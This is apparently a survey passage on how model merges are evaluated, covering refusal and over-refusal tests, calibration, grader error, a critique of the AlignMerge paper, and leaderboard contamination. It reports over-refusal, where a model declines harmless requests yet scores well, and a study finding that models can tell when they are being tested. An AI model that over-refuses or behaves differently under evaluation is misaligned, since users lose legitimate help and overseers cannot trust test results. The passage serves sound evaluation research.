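*AlignMerge* (2025) requires a merge to preserve alignment instead of averaging it with other aims. It limits how far the merged model's behaviour can move from that of a safety expert, using Fisher information, which Fisher Merging also uses to measure a weight's importance. The paper reports the change in alignment score from the safety expert separately from usefulness, so a gain on ordinary tasks can't offset a loss of safety.

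The paper also examines individual replies. Simple merges sometimes leaked technical hints in response to harmful requests, while also getting worse at ordinary tasks. Others refused but then described at length what people typically do in such situations. A test that checks only for a refusal would give these replies full credit, and no method of combining the scores afterwards could correct that error.

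Some of the measures that *AlignMerge* uses to judge the results, such as an index of how well safe and unsafe replies separate inside the model, are also candidates for the quantity that the method keeps within its limit. This favours AlignMerge in the comparison, because a method usually does well on a measure it controls directly. Results from tests that played no part in the merge are more informative, ideally with harmful and harmless requests scored separately.

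## Studies of what alignment tests measure

A model that declines every request would do well on refusal tests and probably also on HaluEval-Wild, which accepts responses where the model admits it can't help. A toxicity classifier would rate its polite refusals as inoffensive. Averaging these three results would rank a useless model near the top. Adding more tests to an alignment score doesn't help if the same bad behaviour scores well on all of them.

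### Refusal paired with over-refusal

A test of over-refusal exposes such a model, and XSTest pairs its 250 harmless prompts with 200 harmful ones that resemble them. Consider two invented merges and a model that declines everything:

| Model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Average of refusal and harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge A | 96% | 40% | 78% |
| Merge B | 88% | 8% | 90% |
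| Declines everything | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Suppose two merged models each receive 100 harmful requests and 500 harmless ones that resemble them. Model A answers 4 of the harmful requests and refuses 200 of the harmless ones, while model B answers 12 and refuses 40. A test that counts only refusals of harmful requests would rank A higher, but choosing A would mean 160 more needless refusals to avoid 8 harmful answers. That could be reasonable if those answers are dangerous enough.

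The two rates also help to separate a model's caution from its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use for the same problem in human judgement, assumes that the model gives each request a degree of suspicion and refuses above some threshold. If suspicion follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of request, the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is

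d′ = z(refusal rate) − z(over-refusal rate)

where z converts a share into the corresponding point on the normal curve. Merge A has a d′ of 2.0 and merge B has 2.6. If someone made merge A less cautious until it too refused 88% of harmful requests, it would still refuse about 20% of the harmless ones, compared with 8% for merge B. Merge B is therefore better at telling the requests apart, as well as less cautious.

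The same calculation applies to two of Yang and colleagues' Llama merges. DELLA gave safe replies to 87% of harmful requests and answered 87% of harmless ones, for a d′ of 2.3. Model Stock gave safe replies to 91% of harmful requests but answered only 29% of harmless ones, for a d′ of 0.8. This suggests that the merges differ in how well they distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, not only in how cautious they are. The estimate is rough, because the harmful and harmless requests came from different benchmarks and a safe reply is not always a refusal.

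Ordinary merging methods may not much improve a model's ability to refuse harmful requests without also refusing harmless ones. *Towards Comprehensive Post Safety Alignment of Large Language Models via Safety Patching* (2024) reports that existing merging techniques, applied directly, did not resolve this conflict between safety and over-refusal. It concludes that merging needs finer control over which weight changes it keeps.

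### What each benchmark family misses

Other families of tests have similar gaps. The table lists how evaluators usually grade each one and what a good score can leave undetected.

| Benchmark family | Usual grading | What a good score can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of harmful requests | a classifier or judging model looks for unsafe replies | refusal of harmless requests |
| Over-refusal | the share of harmless requests answered | compliance with harmful requests |
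| Resistance to adversarial prompts | the share of disguised harmful requests that succeed | attacks that nobody tried |
| Truthfulness | the true option, or agreement with a reference | errors on topics outside the test |
| Hallucination | a judging model compares the reply with a reference | constant admissions of ignorance |
| Instruction following | a program checks stated requirements | a useless reply in the right format |
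| Conversation | a judging model rates or compares replies | confident errors in a well-written reply |
| Calibration | stated confidence compared with accuracy | confidence that never varies |
| Social bias | choices between social groups | refusal to draw justified conclusions |
| Retained capability | ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests | harmful use of the same capability |

Tests of adversarial prompts can also make a merged model look more robust than it is. Merging can leave a model too incoherent to carry out a disguised request, so the attack fails for that reason. Testing the same model on harmless tasks of similar difficulty would reveal this.

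On a hallucination test, evaluators can report both the share of questions a model attempts and the share of those attempts that are correct. If one merged model attempts 90 of 100 questions and gets 63 right, and another attempts 40 and gets 34 right, the second is more accurate when it answers (85% against 70%) but gives 29 fewer correct answers. If a single score counted both correct answers and admissions of ignorance, the second model would score higher, 94 to 73.

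### Calibration and social bias

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are correct 80% of the time. A common measure divides the answers into groups by confidence and averages the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (n_b/n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b, and n is the total number of answers. If a model answers each of 100 questions with 90% confidence and gets 70 right, its calibration error is 0.20.

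A model can have zero calibration error even if its stated confidence gives no useful information about individual answers. For example, a model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% confidence has an error of zero. So does a model that reports 95% on half the questions and 45% on the other half, if it is right that often on each half. The second model is more informative because a user can tell which answers to check. The Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the result (1 for right, 0 for wrong), distinguishes the two models. The first scores 0.21 and the second about 0.15, where lower is better. But the Brier score also improves when a model answers more questions correctly, so calibration studies need both measures.

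Training a model to follow instructions can make it overconfident. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) proposes merging an instruction-tuned model partway back towards its base model to recover calibration. The paper also tested how this affects safety in Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, using mixing proportions from 0.1 to 0.9. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text about social groups, fell as the base model's share grew and settled near the base models' scores of about 43–60%. A merge chosen only for its calibration could therefore produce more toxic text than the instruction-tuned model.

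Scores on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed, with Qwen staying between 60% and 62%. The paper takes this as evidence that merging does not release dangerous capabilities significantly beyond those of the base model. But WMDP tests only what a model knows. If merging left that knowledge intact but made the model less likely to refuse to help someone use it, the score would not change.

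*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* also argues that a merge of a base model and its instruction-tuned version is always at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. This does not follow, because merged models can score below both of their parents, as Sigrist and Waldis found in mathematics. A partly merged model may also follow instructions much better than the base model while refusing less than the instruction-tuned one, so it could be more useful than either parent to someone with a harmful request.

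Bias tests, like refusal tests, can reward caution. BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes, has two versions of each question. The first gives too little information, so the correct answer is "can't be determined". The second includes the missing facts. A model that always answered "can't be determined" would get every question right in the first version and wrong in the second. A merge that seems to reduce bias might therefore just be worse at using the facts. Evaluators can check for this by reporting scores for the two versions separately, along with a general reading test.

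### Errors by automatic graders

Most alignment tests produce text, and a program or another model has to decide whether each reply is a refusal, a harmful answer or a good one. Suppose that a grader recognises a share s of real refusals and wrongly counts a share f of other replies as refusals. If the true refusal rate is r, the measured rate is

m = sr + f(1 − r)

When s and f are the same for two merges, the grader shrinks the difference between them to s − f times its true size but keeps their order. The order can change if the grader makes more mistakes on one merge than on the other. Suppose two merges both refuse 90% of harmful requests, and f is 5% for each. If the grader recognises 95% of the first merge's refusals but only 75% of the second's, it reports refusal rates of 86% and 68%, an 18-point gap caused entirely by grader error.

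A grader that looks for fixed phrases would miss a refusal worded differently. This could easily happen with merged models, because each expert may have learned its own way of refusing.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) measured how often six automatic graders agreed with the majority verdict of human experts on whether a reply complied with a harmful request. Across 300 replies, phrase matching agreed with the experts on only 56%, while the best grader, Llama 3 70B with written instructions, agreed on 91%. Even an error rate of 9% is larger than many of the differences between merging methods. The errors matter less if they affect all merges equally, which researchers can check by labelling a sample of replies from each merge by hand.

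Roy, Patel and colleagues (2025) introduced AlignMerge in *Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints*. They detect refusals with phrase matching and a small classifier, score harmfulness and helpfulness with a judging model, and measure toxicity with a separate classifier. The toxicity classifier detects language such as insults, threats and profanity, so it would probably give dangerous instructions in neutral language a low toxicity score. Using several graders helps because they are unlikely to make all the same mistakes.

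Models that judge open conversation tend to prefer long answers. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 for either concise or verbose answers, and a judging model compared these with GPT-4's standard answers. The concise answers won 22.9% of the time and the verbose ones 64.3%. A statistical correction for length narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and a leaderboard based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

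A merge that inherits a wordy style from one expert could score higher on a conversation test because its replies are longer. Researchers should therefore report each merge's average reply length alongside its conversation score, or correct the score for length.

### Alignment scores and general capability

Some alignment scores rise mainly because a model becomes more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) combined each model's results on ordinary capability benchmarks into one number, using the weighting that captured the most variation between models, and calculated its rank correlation with each safety benchmark. Many safety benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, correlated strongly with general capability, as did the Brier score. Calibration error correlated much less.

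An alignment test can still be useful if its scores correlate strongly with general capability. A model with more general knowledge should repeat fewer falsehoods, which benefits users whatever the cause. But the correlation makes a higher TruthfulQA score weak evidence that a merging method preserves honesty in particular. If merge A beats merge B by 3 points on TruthfulQA and by a similar amount on MMLU, the simplest explanation is that merge A has more general knowledge.

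The correlations in *Safetywashing* were computed across models of very different ability, so they may not hold among merges of the same experts, which are much more alike. Researchers can test this by plotting alignment scores against capability scores for all the merges in a study. If a method produces a merge that scores higher on alignment than others of equal capability, there is stronger evidence that the method preserved something specific to alignment.

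Test scores can also mislead if a model recognises the test and behaves differently in ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the one from a test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human raters.

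The experiment shows that models can recognise tests, but it does not show that they behave better when they do. It also did not examine merged models. Merging could affect test recognition and safe behaviour separately, since different expert models may have learned them. Comparing merged models on a standard benchmark and on similar requests from real users would show whether their ranking changes.

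### AlignMerge and its alignment index

AlignMerge's limit on lost alignment relies on the Alignment Quality Index (AQI), its measure of how well safe and unsafe replies separate inside the model. Roy and colleagues represent each reply as a point computed from the model's internal signals. Let S_B be the squared distance between the centre of the safe points and the centre of the unsafe points, S_W the sum of all points' squared distances from their own centre, and n the number of points. Apart from small constants that prevent division by zero, the index in the paper's appendix is

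AQI = α · S_B/S_W + β · n · S_B/S_W

AQI's two terms come from two standard measures of clustering and are weighted by α and β. Both are multiples of the same ratio, so combining them adds no information about a given set of replies. If merging halves the distance between the centres and leaves the spread unchanged, AQI falls to a quarter of its previous value.

AlignMerge adjusts the merged weights to minimise the sum of three penalties: one that grows with distance from the experts, one for weight changes in directions to which alignment is sensitive, and one that applies when AQI falls below a target. The scores Roy and colleagues use to compare AlignMerge with other methods include AQI, how often AQI misses its target, movement in the sensitive directions and distance from the experts. These four scores mainly show whether the optimisation worked, because the penalties target the same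 quantities.

The target AQI is a fraction of the instruction-tuned base model's AQI in the main text, but a fraction of the safety expert's in the appendix. On Llama 3 8B, these two models score 0.62 and 0.78, so TIES, with 0.67, would meet the first target but not the second. According to the appendix, AQI may fall below the target by a small margin without a penalty, but the printed formula penalises any model that does not exceed the target by that margin.

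The toxicity classifier, the judging model and the usefulness tests give more independent evidence. The closest competitors are SafeMerge and MergeAlign, two earlier methods designed for safety. SafeMerge replaces layers of a task expert that conflict with a safety expert, and MergeAlign sets the merging coefficients using artificial safety data. The table gives some of the results for Llama 3 8B.

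| Model | AQI | Toxic replies | Judge's alignment score | Instruction following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model (instruction-tuned) | 0.62 | 18.4% | 7.4 | 78.2 |
| Safety expert | 0.78 | 6.1% | 8.3 | 74.6 |
| Weight averaging | 0.59 | 22.7% | 7.0 | 82.0 |
| TIES | 0.67 | 17.6% | 7.6 | 81.5 |
| SafeMerge | 0.72 | 11.8% | 7.9 | 80.9 |
| MergeAlign | 0.73 | 10.5% | 8.0 | 81.2 |
| AlignMerge | 0.77 | 8.3% | 8.4 | 82.0 |
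| AlignMerge without the AQI penalty | 0.71 | 13.9% | 7.8 | 82.3 |

Taken at face value, these figures support AlignMerge. It produced fewer toxic replies than the other merges and followed instructions as well as weight averaging. Removing the AQI penalty raised the toxicity rate from 8.3% to 13.9%, so maintaining AQI seems to reduce toxicity, which the method does not optimise directly.

The measures are not fully independent, because the safety expert, AQI and the safety tests all draw on Anthropic's HH dataset of conversations. The test examples are separate from those used to compute AQI, but three sets of adversarial prompts are also rewritten from HH. Good results might therefore not extend to other kinds of harmful request.

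The labels may also be wrong, because Roy and colleagues label the preferred reply in each HH pair safe and the rejected one unsafe. A rejected reply is only the worse of two replies to the same prompt and may be harmless. The safety test discards the replies and keeps the prompts, so the same prompt could count as safe or unsafe depending on which reply it came with. The main results tables also lack an over-refusal score. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that a model that refuses everything could have a high AQI, and they rely on tests of usefulness to detect this. Those tests use ordinary instructions, which a model could answer well while still refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous.

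AlignMerge also involves much more training than the methods it is compared with. On Llama, it takes 2,000 optimisation steps, each using 128 prompts from HH and 128 from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. That is 256,000 Alpaca prompts, or more than five passes through the 48,000 examples used to train the task expert. The usefulness tests come from the rest of Alpaca. Weight averaging and TIES receive no such training, so a fairer comparison would fine-tune their merged models on the same data for the same number of steps.

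### Regularities in the AlignMerge results

The scores for the other four model families differ from one another by constant amounts, which needs an explanation. Each table lists AQI for the same thirteen models, including the base model, the experts and the merges. Every Qwen2 score is exactly 0.01 below the corresponding Mistral score, every Phi-3.5 score is exactly 0.01 above it, and every Gemma 2 score is exactly 0.02 above it.

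| Model | Mistral 7B | Qwen2 | Phi-3.5 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Safety expert | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Weight averaging | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| TIES | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| MergeAlign | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| AlignMerge | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

These families have different architectures and training data, and the size of the AlignMerge experiment varied between them. Separate measurements would be very unlikely to agree this closely in all thirteen rows. The toxicity rates are nearly as regular, with Qwen2's rate 0.4 to 0.7 points above Mistral's in every row.

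The paper's summary of the four families also disagrees with its detailed tables. The summary lists a toxicity rate of 23.4% for weight averaging, but the four individual rates average 16.9%. For AlignMerge, the two figures are almost the same, 8.9% and 8.8%. AlignMerge's lead is therefore 14.5 points in the summary but 8.1 in the detailed tables. Roy and colleagues state that the magnitudes in one illustration of weight changes are simulated, but they present the tables as measurements.

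Without the models' replies and an independent replication, the tables cannot support the claim that AlignMerge works across five model families, though these problems don't prove that the method fails. The paper's general idea, that a merge should meet a minimum standard of alignment, does not depend on these results. Researchers could apply it using measured refusal and over-refusal rates instead of AQI.

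### When one ingredient is unsafe

Merging can also lower safety because one of the experts is unsafe. According to Roy and colleagues, *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues, found that a single misaligned expert can dominate a merge, and that a merge can be misaligned even when each expert is safe. Song and Zheng likewise warn that a merged model may behave unsafely in ways that none of the original models did.

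Testing the experts before merging should reveal whether one is unsafe, but only a test of the merged model can reveal a problem caused by combining them. Comparing the merged model's score with the average of its experts' scores helps to distinguish these causes. On Llama 3 8B, the safety expert and the two task experts of Roy and colleagues have toxicity rates of 6.1%, 25.8% and 24.1%, an average of 18.7%. Weight averaging produced 22.7%, worse than the average but better than either task expert. On the other four families, it came within about 0.1 points of the average, so those tables show no extra loss from merging. Given the tables' other regularities, this is weak evidence either way.

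Capability tests would not detect either problem. For example, Hitit and colleagues included an expert that no longer tended to refuse requests in their Llama 3.2 3B merges, but they tested only knowledge and reasoning. A merge could have improved on every test while becoming less likely to refuse, so their conclusion that Task Arithmetic reliably improves on the base model applies only to capability.

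### Which tests a claim needs

The tests a study needs depend on what it claims about a merging method:

| Claim about the merge | Tests needed |
|---|---|
| It refuses harmful requests better | refusal, adversarial prompts and over-refusal |
| It is more honest | truthfulness, hallucination with the share of questions attempted, and calibration |
| It is more helpful | instruction following, conversation corrected for length, and over-refusal |
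| It is less biased | bias questions with and without the deciding facts, and retained capability |
| It preserves alignment while adding a skill | all the alignment families before and after merging, and a test of the new skill |

A study that tests only refusal can still be useful if it claims only that refusals increased. "Better aligned" is a much broader claim. It holds under every weighting of the test families only if the method does at least as well on all of them.

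The main objection to such broad testing is that it could take far longer than the merging itself. Merging takes minutes, and a search may produce hundreds of candidates, each of which would need every test. Song and Zheng consider exhaustive safety evaluation of merged models intractable because experts can be combined in too many ways.

Researchers can compare merging methods without exhaustive testing. HarmBench, XSTest, IFEval and TruthfulQA together have about 2,200 prompts, fewer than half as many as MATH alone. Researchers can use small samples of these to reject poor candidates, then run the full tests, with new questions, on each method's final merge. They can reserve adversarial testing and checking the graders by hand for the few merges their conclusions depend on. This won't find every unsafe behaviour, so anyone planning to release a merged model needs to test it further.

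## Observation of leaderboards and released models

Most merged models are never tested in a controlled experiment. People publish them with a few benchmark scores, which others use to decide which models to download or merge again. The largest public record of these scores is the Open LLM Leaderboard, run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. According to Hugging Face's *OpenEvals*, the leaderboard has evaluated more than 11,000 models since 2023. In the winter of 2023–24, merged models took many of its top places, and users found that some of them descended from models trained on the test questions.

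### Merges at the top of the leaderboard

The leaderboard opened in summer 2023, according to Latent Space's *benchmarks 201*. Its first version ranked models by their average score on six tests: ARC, MMLU, TruthfulQA, GSM8K, and the commonsense tests HellaSwag and Winogrande. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* reports more than 2 million visitors in ten months, so a high rank brought a model a lot of attention.

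By about December 2023, merges of Mistral 7B ranked above models with up to ten times as many parameters. In *Request for separate Leaderboard for Merged Models*, ajibawa-2023 asked for a separate ranking because soon after someone fully fine-tuned a model, others would merge it and outrank the original. Hugging Face declined, saying that some merges were of high quality. It instead introduced a "merge" tag and later hid tagged models by default, though users could show them again with a checkbox.

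gate369, in *Disconcerting Perception Surrounding Invisible "Merge" Due to Open LLM Leaderboard Defaults*, complained that this made merging look disreputable. The maintainers replied that they could rarely reconstruct what data a merge contained, because people were merging merges of other merges, some of which no longer existed. They had also noticed that after a few rounds of merging and fine-tuning, models often had good test scores that did not carry over to actual use.

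Some model authors then removed the tag so their models would reappear in the main view. Hugging Face responded with an automatic filter, described in its *Announcement*, that treated a model as a merge if, for example, its name or description contained "merge". The filter wrongly flagged some ordinary fine-tuned models and missed about 40 merges, which the maintainers flagged by hand after users reported them.

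People also disagreed about what counts as a merge. Hugging Face counted a fine-tuned version of a merge, but not a model made by duplicating layers of a single model. At first it did not count mixture-of-experts models, which keep the weights of several experts separate and send each word to some of them. In *Merge tags for MoE models*, the maintainers say that they hide by default any such model assembled from existing models, and offer a separate filter for the rest.

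The labels remained unreliable in the second version of the leaderboard. In August 2024, CoolSpring found entries categorised as merges that also carried the label "Not_Merged" (*Incorrect hide filters on some models*). fblgit reported merges submitted as ordinary models, including some in the top 50 (*merged models marked as non merged in the leaderboard*). Anyone who uses these labels to compare merges with other models will therefore misclassify some models.

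### How a merge inherits test questions

A model is contaminated if its training data included test questions or very similar ones. Merging can pass contamination on to the merged model because the experts' weight changes include whatever they memorised. Experts trained on the same leaked questions may share the changes that store the answers, and averaging preserves shared changes while shrinking unrelated ones.

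The effect of leaked test data in one expert can also survive merging, as some single facts did in the merges by Rahamim and colleagues. If one expert was trained on test data from TruthfulQA and another on test data from GSM8K, their merge may score higher on both benchmarks. In the discussion that gate369 opened, one leaderboard user suggested that small amounts of contamination in each ingredient add up. This is plausible, but the discussion contains no test of it.

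The best-documented case of contamination involves two preference-training datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar. In *UltraFeedback contamination with TruthfulQA*, natolambert warned that UltraFeedback included prompts from TruthfulQA. Hugging Face asked for a list of affected models and later closed the discussion for inactivity. A second discussion, *Potential data contamination with regards to ultrafeedback-binarized and Nectar datasets*, reported the same problem in a version of UltraFeedback and in Nectar. A user then listed ten of the top 20 models as having apparent links to this data, but two turned out to come from a cleaned version. Hugging Face tested the suspect models, found contamination on at least TruthfulQA, and flagged them.

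One line of descent on that list had four steps:

| Model | How its makers built it |
|---|---|
| LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO | fine-tuned on Nectar |
| trinity-v1 | merge that includes LeoScorpius-7B-Chat-DPO |
| go-bruins-v2.1.1 | based on trinity-v1 |
| GreenNodeLM-v3olet-7B | includes go-bruins-v2.1.1 |

The makers of the last model could have contaminated it without handling Nectar. Such inherited contamination is also difficult to detect, because the test that Hugging Face used needs a reference model, and testers have to know a model's ancestry to choose one. If the reference model was also trained on the questions, the test could miss the contamination.

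The evidence in other cases was more circumstantial. rishiraj's *The Unintended Consequences of Model Merging in the AI Landscape* describes how Marcoroni-7B-v3 spread through merges. The model scored 5 points higher on TruthfulQA than the model it was fine-tuned from, which one user considered impossible without contamination. By the time it disappeared from Hugging Face, people had used it in many merges. Through two intermediate models, it became an ancestor of Maxime Labonne's Beagle14-7B and NeuralBeagle14-7B. Labonne said that Hugging Face should flag all of these models, including his own. But Hugging Face never officially flagged Marcoroni-7B-v3, and the discussion contains no contamination test result for it.

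In a third case, MichaelKarpe, in *[FLAG] Garrulus and Turdus based models*, listed several merges built on two models contaminated with the Winogrande test. The maker of Turdus, one of the two, had acknowledged the contamination. MichaelKarpe added that every 7B model ranked above NeuralBeagle14-7B appeared to be contaminated, and NeuralBeagle14-7B was also under suspicion.

A leak in one test was enough to affect the ranking. With six equally weighted tests, 6 extra points on Winogrande raise the average by 1 point. By comparison, users complained that people were submitting new versions every few days to gain a fraction of a point.

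The same risk exists in controlled experiments that merge public models, such as the one by Hitit and colleagues. If several of their twelve experts for a base model had seen the same test questions, averaging would have preserved the resulting gain in score. There is no specific evidence that this happened. Researchers who train their own experts, as He and colleagues did, can check the training data.

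### Repeated selection on the same tests

Even without leaked questions, repeatedly merging the top-ranked models adapts them to the leaderboard. Each round keeps models partly for their ability and partly because they happen to suit its questions. On a multiple-choice test scored from probabilities, a model that gets a question right by luck will get it right every time. If both parent models give that answer, their merge usually will too. The selection bias from one round can therefore carry over into the next and grow.

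By June 2024, Hugging Face had evaluated more than 7,500 models, and some of the top-ranked models had gone through more than 20 successive steps of fine-tuning or merging. The benchmark questions were public, so people could test any number of candidates privately and submit only the best.

Selection can also reward a model for how it formats answers. The first version of the leaderboard ended GSM8K answers at the first colon, which cut off many longer solutions. Several capable models, mostly from the company 01.AI, scored zero for this reason. A merged model that wrote fewer colons could have gained many points without solving any more problems.

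### The second version and the end of the leaderboard

Hugging Face replaced all six tests in June 2024. It gave three reasons: models had reached human level on several of the old tests, GSM8K and TruthfulQA had appeared in training data, and some tests contained errors. The new tests (MMLU-Pro, GPQA, MuSR, BBH, IFEval and the hardest level of MATH) covered knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and mathematics. Hugging Face chose them partly because models showed little sign of contamination on them.

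Hugging Face also changed the average. Each raw score now became

100 × (score − chance)/(100 − chance)

where "chance" is the score expected from random guessing. This differs from normalised performance, which compares a merge with its experts. Hugging Face illustrates the effect with two invented models. Model A scores 0 on a written test and 52 on a test with two options per question, and model B scores 10 and 40. Their raw averages are 26 and 25. After the conversion, with scores below chance counted as zero, the averages are 2 and 5, so model B moves ahead.

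*Challenging Human-Level Models* reports that some models moved by as many as 59 places. Hugging Face first evaluated models chosen by its staff and the community, mostly from well-known developers, so these changes are not a natural experiment on whether merges had really improved. For the same reason, the absence of amateur merges from the first top ten is not evidence against merging. Some models with high GSM8K scores fell almost to zero on the new mathematics test, as would be expected if they had memorised GSM8K. However, the new problems were also much harder and required a specific output format, and Hugging Face's account does not separate merges from other models.

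In February 2025, Hugging Face rescored 3,751 submissions because its software had rejected some correct mathematics answers over their formatting. According to *Benchmark Leaderboards Need Footnotes, Not Just Rankings*, rescoring the same models raised the average on that test by 4.66 points and moved some models more than 200 places in the overall ranking.

On 14 March 2025, burtenshaw wrote on Hugging Face that the leaderboard had been retired and recommended several others, including Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers. In its *FAQ*, Hugging Face still warned that merges "can show superior test results but do not always apply for real-world situations".

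### Did the merges improve outside the leaderboard?

Several users thought contaminated models could still be good. In the discussion of the UltraFeedback and Nectar datasets, one person who used models for fantasy role-play preferred the contaminated go-bruins-v2.1.1 to models with 13 and 20 billion parameters. Another found it the best of the 7B models at humour and emotional context. Labonne asked for his merges to be flagged, but wrote that current merges seemed better than uncontaminated models. fblgit, who also built models for the leaderboard, argued that a few leaked GSM8K questions could not explain a 2-point gain on ARC.

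Phil337, a user who tried many of these models on his own questions, found that merges had fewer obvious weaknesses than the models they were made from, but were worse than some of those models at logic and coding. Mixtral, a larger model with a leaderboard score of 72.6, answered most of his hard questions, while go-bruins and the other models based on Mistral 7B failed nearly all of them. He thought go-bruins deserved a score of about 66 instead of its official 75, though he still considered 66 very good for a model of its size.

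These judgements are compatible, because a model can be pleasant to talk to and also have an inflated mathematics score. They come from real use, which benchmarks often fail to represent, and they involve questions that no one had used to select models. But the users knew which model they were testing and did not publish their questions or results. The ARC argument is also weak, because repeated selection can raise an ARC score even if no ARC data has leaked.

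The leaderboard's data, though extensive, can't isolate the effect of merging, because people tend to merge models that already rank highly and choose which versions to submit. Comparing the average merge with the average fine-tuned model would therefore partly measure how good the source models were and how many versions people tried. A better comparison would test each merge against its own source models on new questions, with the training data of every ancestor known.

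### What developers report about released models

Companies that train their own experts can avoid the problem of unknown ancestry. Cohere's technical report, *Command A* (2025), describes merging within a single domain. Cohere trained several copies of its multilingual expert with the same settings but different random seeds, then averaged them. Averaging slightly improved the expert after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers, but did not help after preference tuning.

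One possible explanation is that averaging removes some random variation between training runs, and that preference tuning leaves less to remove. Cohere's result concerns copies of one expert, so it provides little evidence about combining experts in different subjects, which the *SimMerge* experiments tested.

*Souper-Model* (Maiti, Budhiraja and colleagues, 2025) reports in detail which scores rise and fall after a merge. The researchers, most of them at Meta, merged public models that call external software, using the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a test of tool use with several task categories.

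### Choosing ingredients by benchmark category

The method of Maiti and colleagues, Soup of Category Experts (SoCE), relies on the fact that models good at one category of a benchmark may be poor at another. Across the models on the BFCL leaderboard, scores on different kinds of multi-turn conversation had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98. But the correlation between basic multi-turn tasks and single requests collected from real users was only 0.07. One model is therefore unlikely to be the best at both. SoCE has four steps:

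1. Calculate the correlation between every pair of categories across the candidate models, and keep each category that correlates weakly with at least one other.
2. Choose the best model for each of these categories.
3. Try combinations of weights from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 that add up to 1, along with equal weights, and keep the combination with the highest average over all categories.
4. Average the chosen models with those weights.

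The table gives BFCL accuracy for merges of four 70B models and five 8B models.

| Model | 70B | 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Best single ingredient | 78.56 | 72.37 |
| Equal average of all candidates | 68.33 | 69.80 |
| Equal average of the chosen models | 78.40 | 74.01 |
| SoCE, with searched weights | 80.68 | 76.50 |

Choosing which models to merge made the larger difference, adding 10.1 points at 70B and 4.2 at 8B. Some of this gain may come simply from leaving out CoALM, which scored about 54 at both sizes. Comparing the result with the average of the models that rank highest overall would show whether the correlations themselves help.

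At 70B, the equal average of the chosen models scored slightly worse than the best ingredient, so SoCE's lead over that ingredient depends entirely on the weight search. That search maximises the BFCL score reported in the table. With three ingredients, SoCE tries 36 weight combinations, plus equal weights, on the test questions and keeps the best. The candidate models also came from a public leaderboard. SoCE thus does systematically what users of the Open LLM Leaderboard did informally, and its record BFCL score needs confirmation on new questions.

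Maiti and colleagues ran the 8B merge on other tests as a partial check, including LongBench, which measures how well a model uses long texts, and TQA, which is probably TruthfulQA.

| Model | TQA | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | LongBench | BFCL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE | 53.3 | 67.8 | 34.1 | 30.9 | 68.7 |
| xLAM | 54.2 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 24.4 | 72.4 |
| watt-tool | 54.1 | 56.0 | 34.2 | 22.7 | 67.8 |
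| SoCE | 54.3 | 64.0 | 38.9 | 24.7 | 76.5 |
| TIES | 55.0 | 48.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 43.8 |
| DARE | 54.8 | 49.7 | 7.7 | 6.3 | 44.4 |
| DARE-TIES | 54.5 | 47.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 | 43.4 |

SoCE beat the best of these three ingredients by 4.7 points on MMLU-Pro, which the weight search did not use. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so the 95% confidence interval for an unpaired difference is about ±1.2 points. This result is better evidence than the leaderboard discussions that merging public models can improve scores on a test the merge was not tuned for. But the table has no score for the base model, so the merge may only have recovered knowledge that the ingredients lost when they specialised in tool use.

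SoCE scored lower than ToolACE on other benchmarks, by 6.2 points on LongBench and 3.8 on IFEval, though the IFEval gap is within the margin of error. A user who wanted to process long documents would do better with ToolACE than with the merge.

TIES has the highest TQA score in the table but scored below 9% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing among ten options would give about 10%. A score below chance suggests that many of its answers were unreadable as well as wrong. Maiti and colleagues conclude that TIES and DARE can destroy abilities that require precision. The settings may also be responsible. The table gives no merging coefficient for TIES or DARE, and Hitit and colleagues found that TIES is very sensitive to this coefficient. SoCE, in contrast, had its weights tuned on BFCL.
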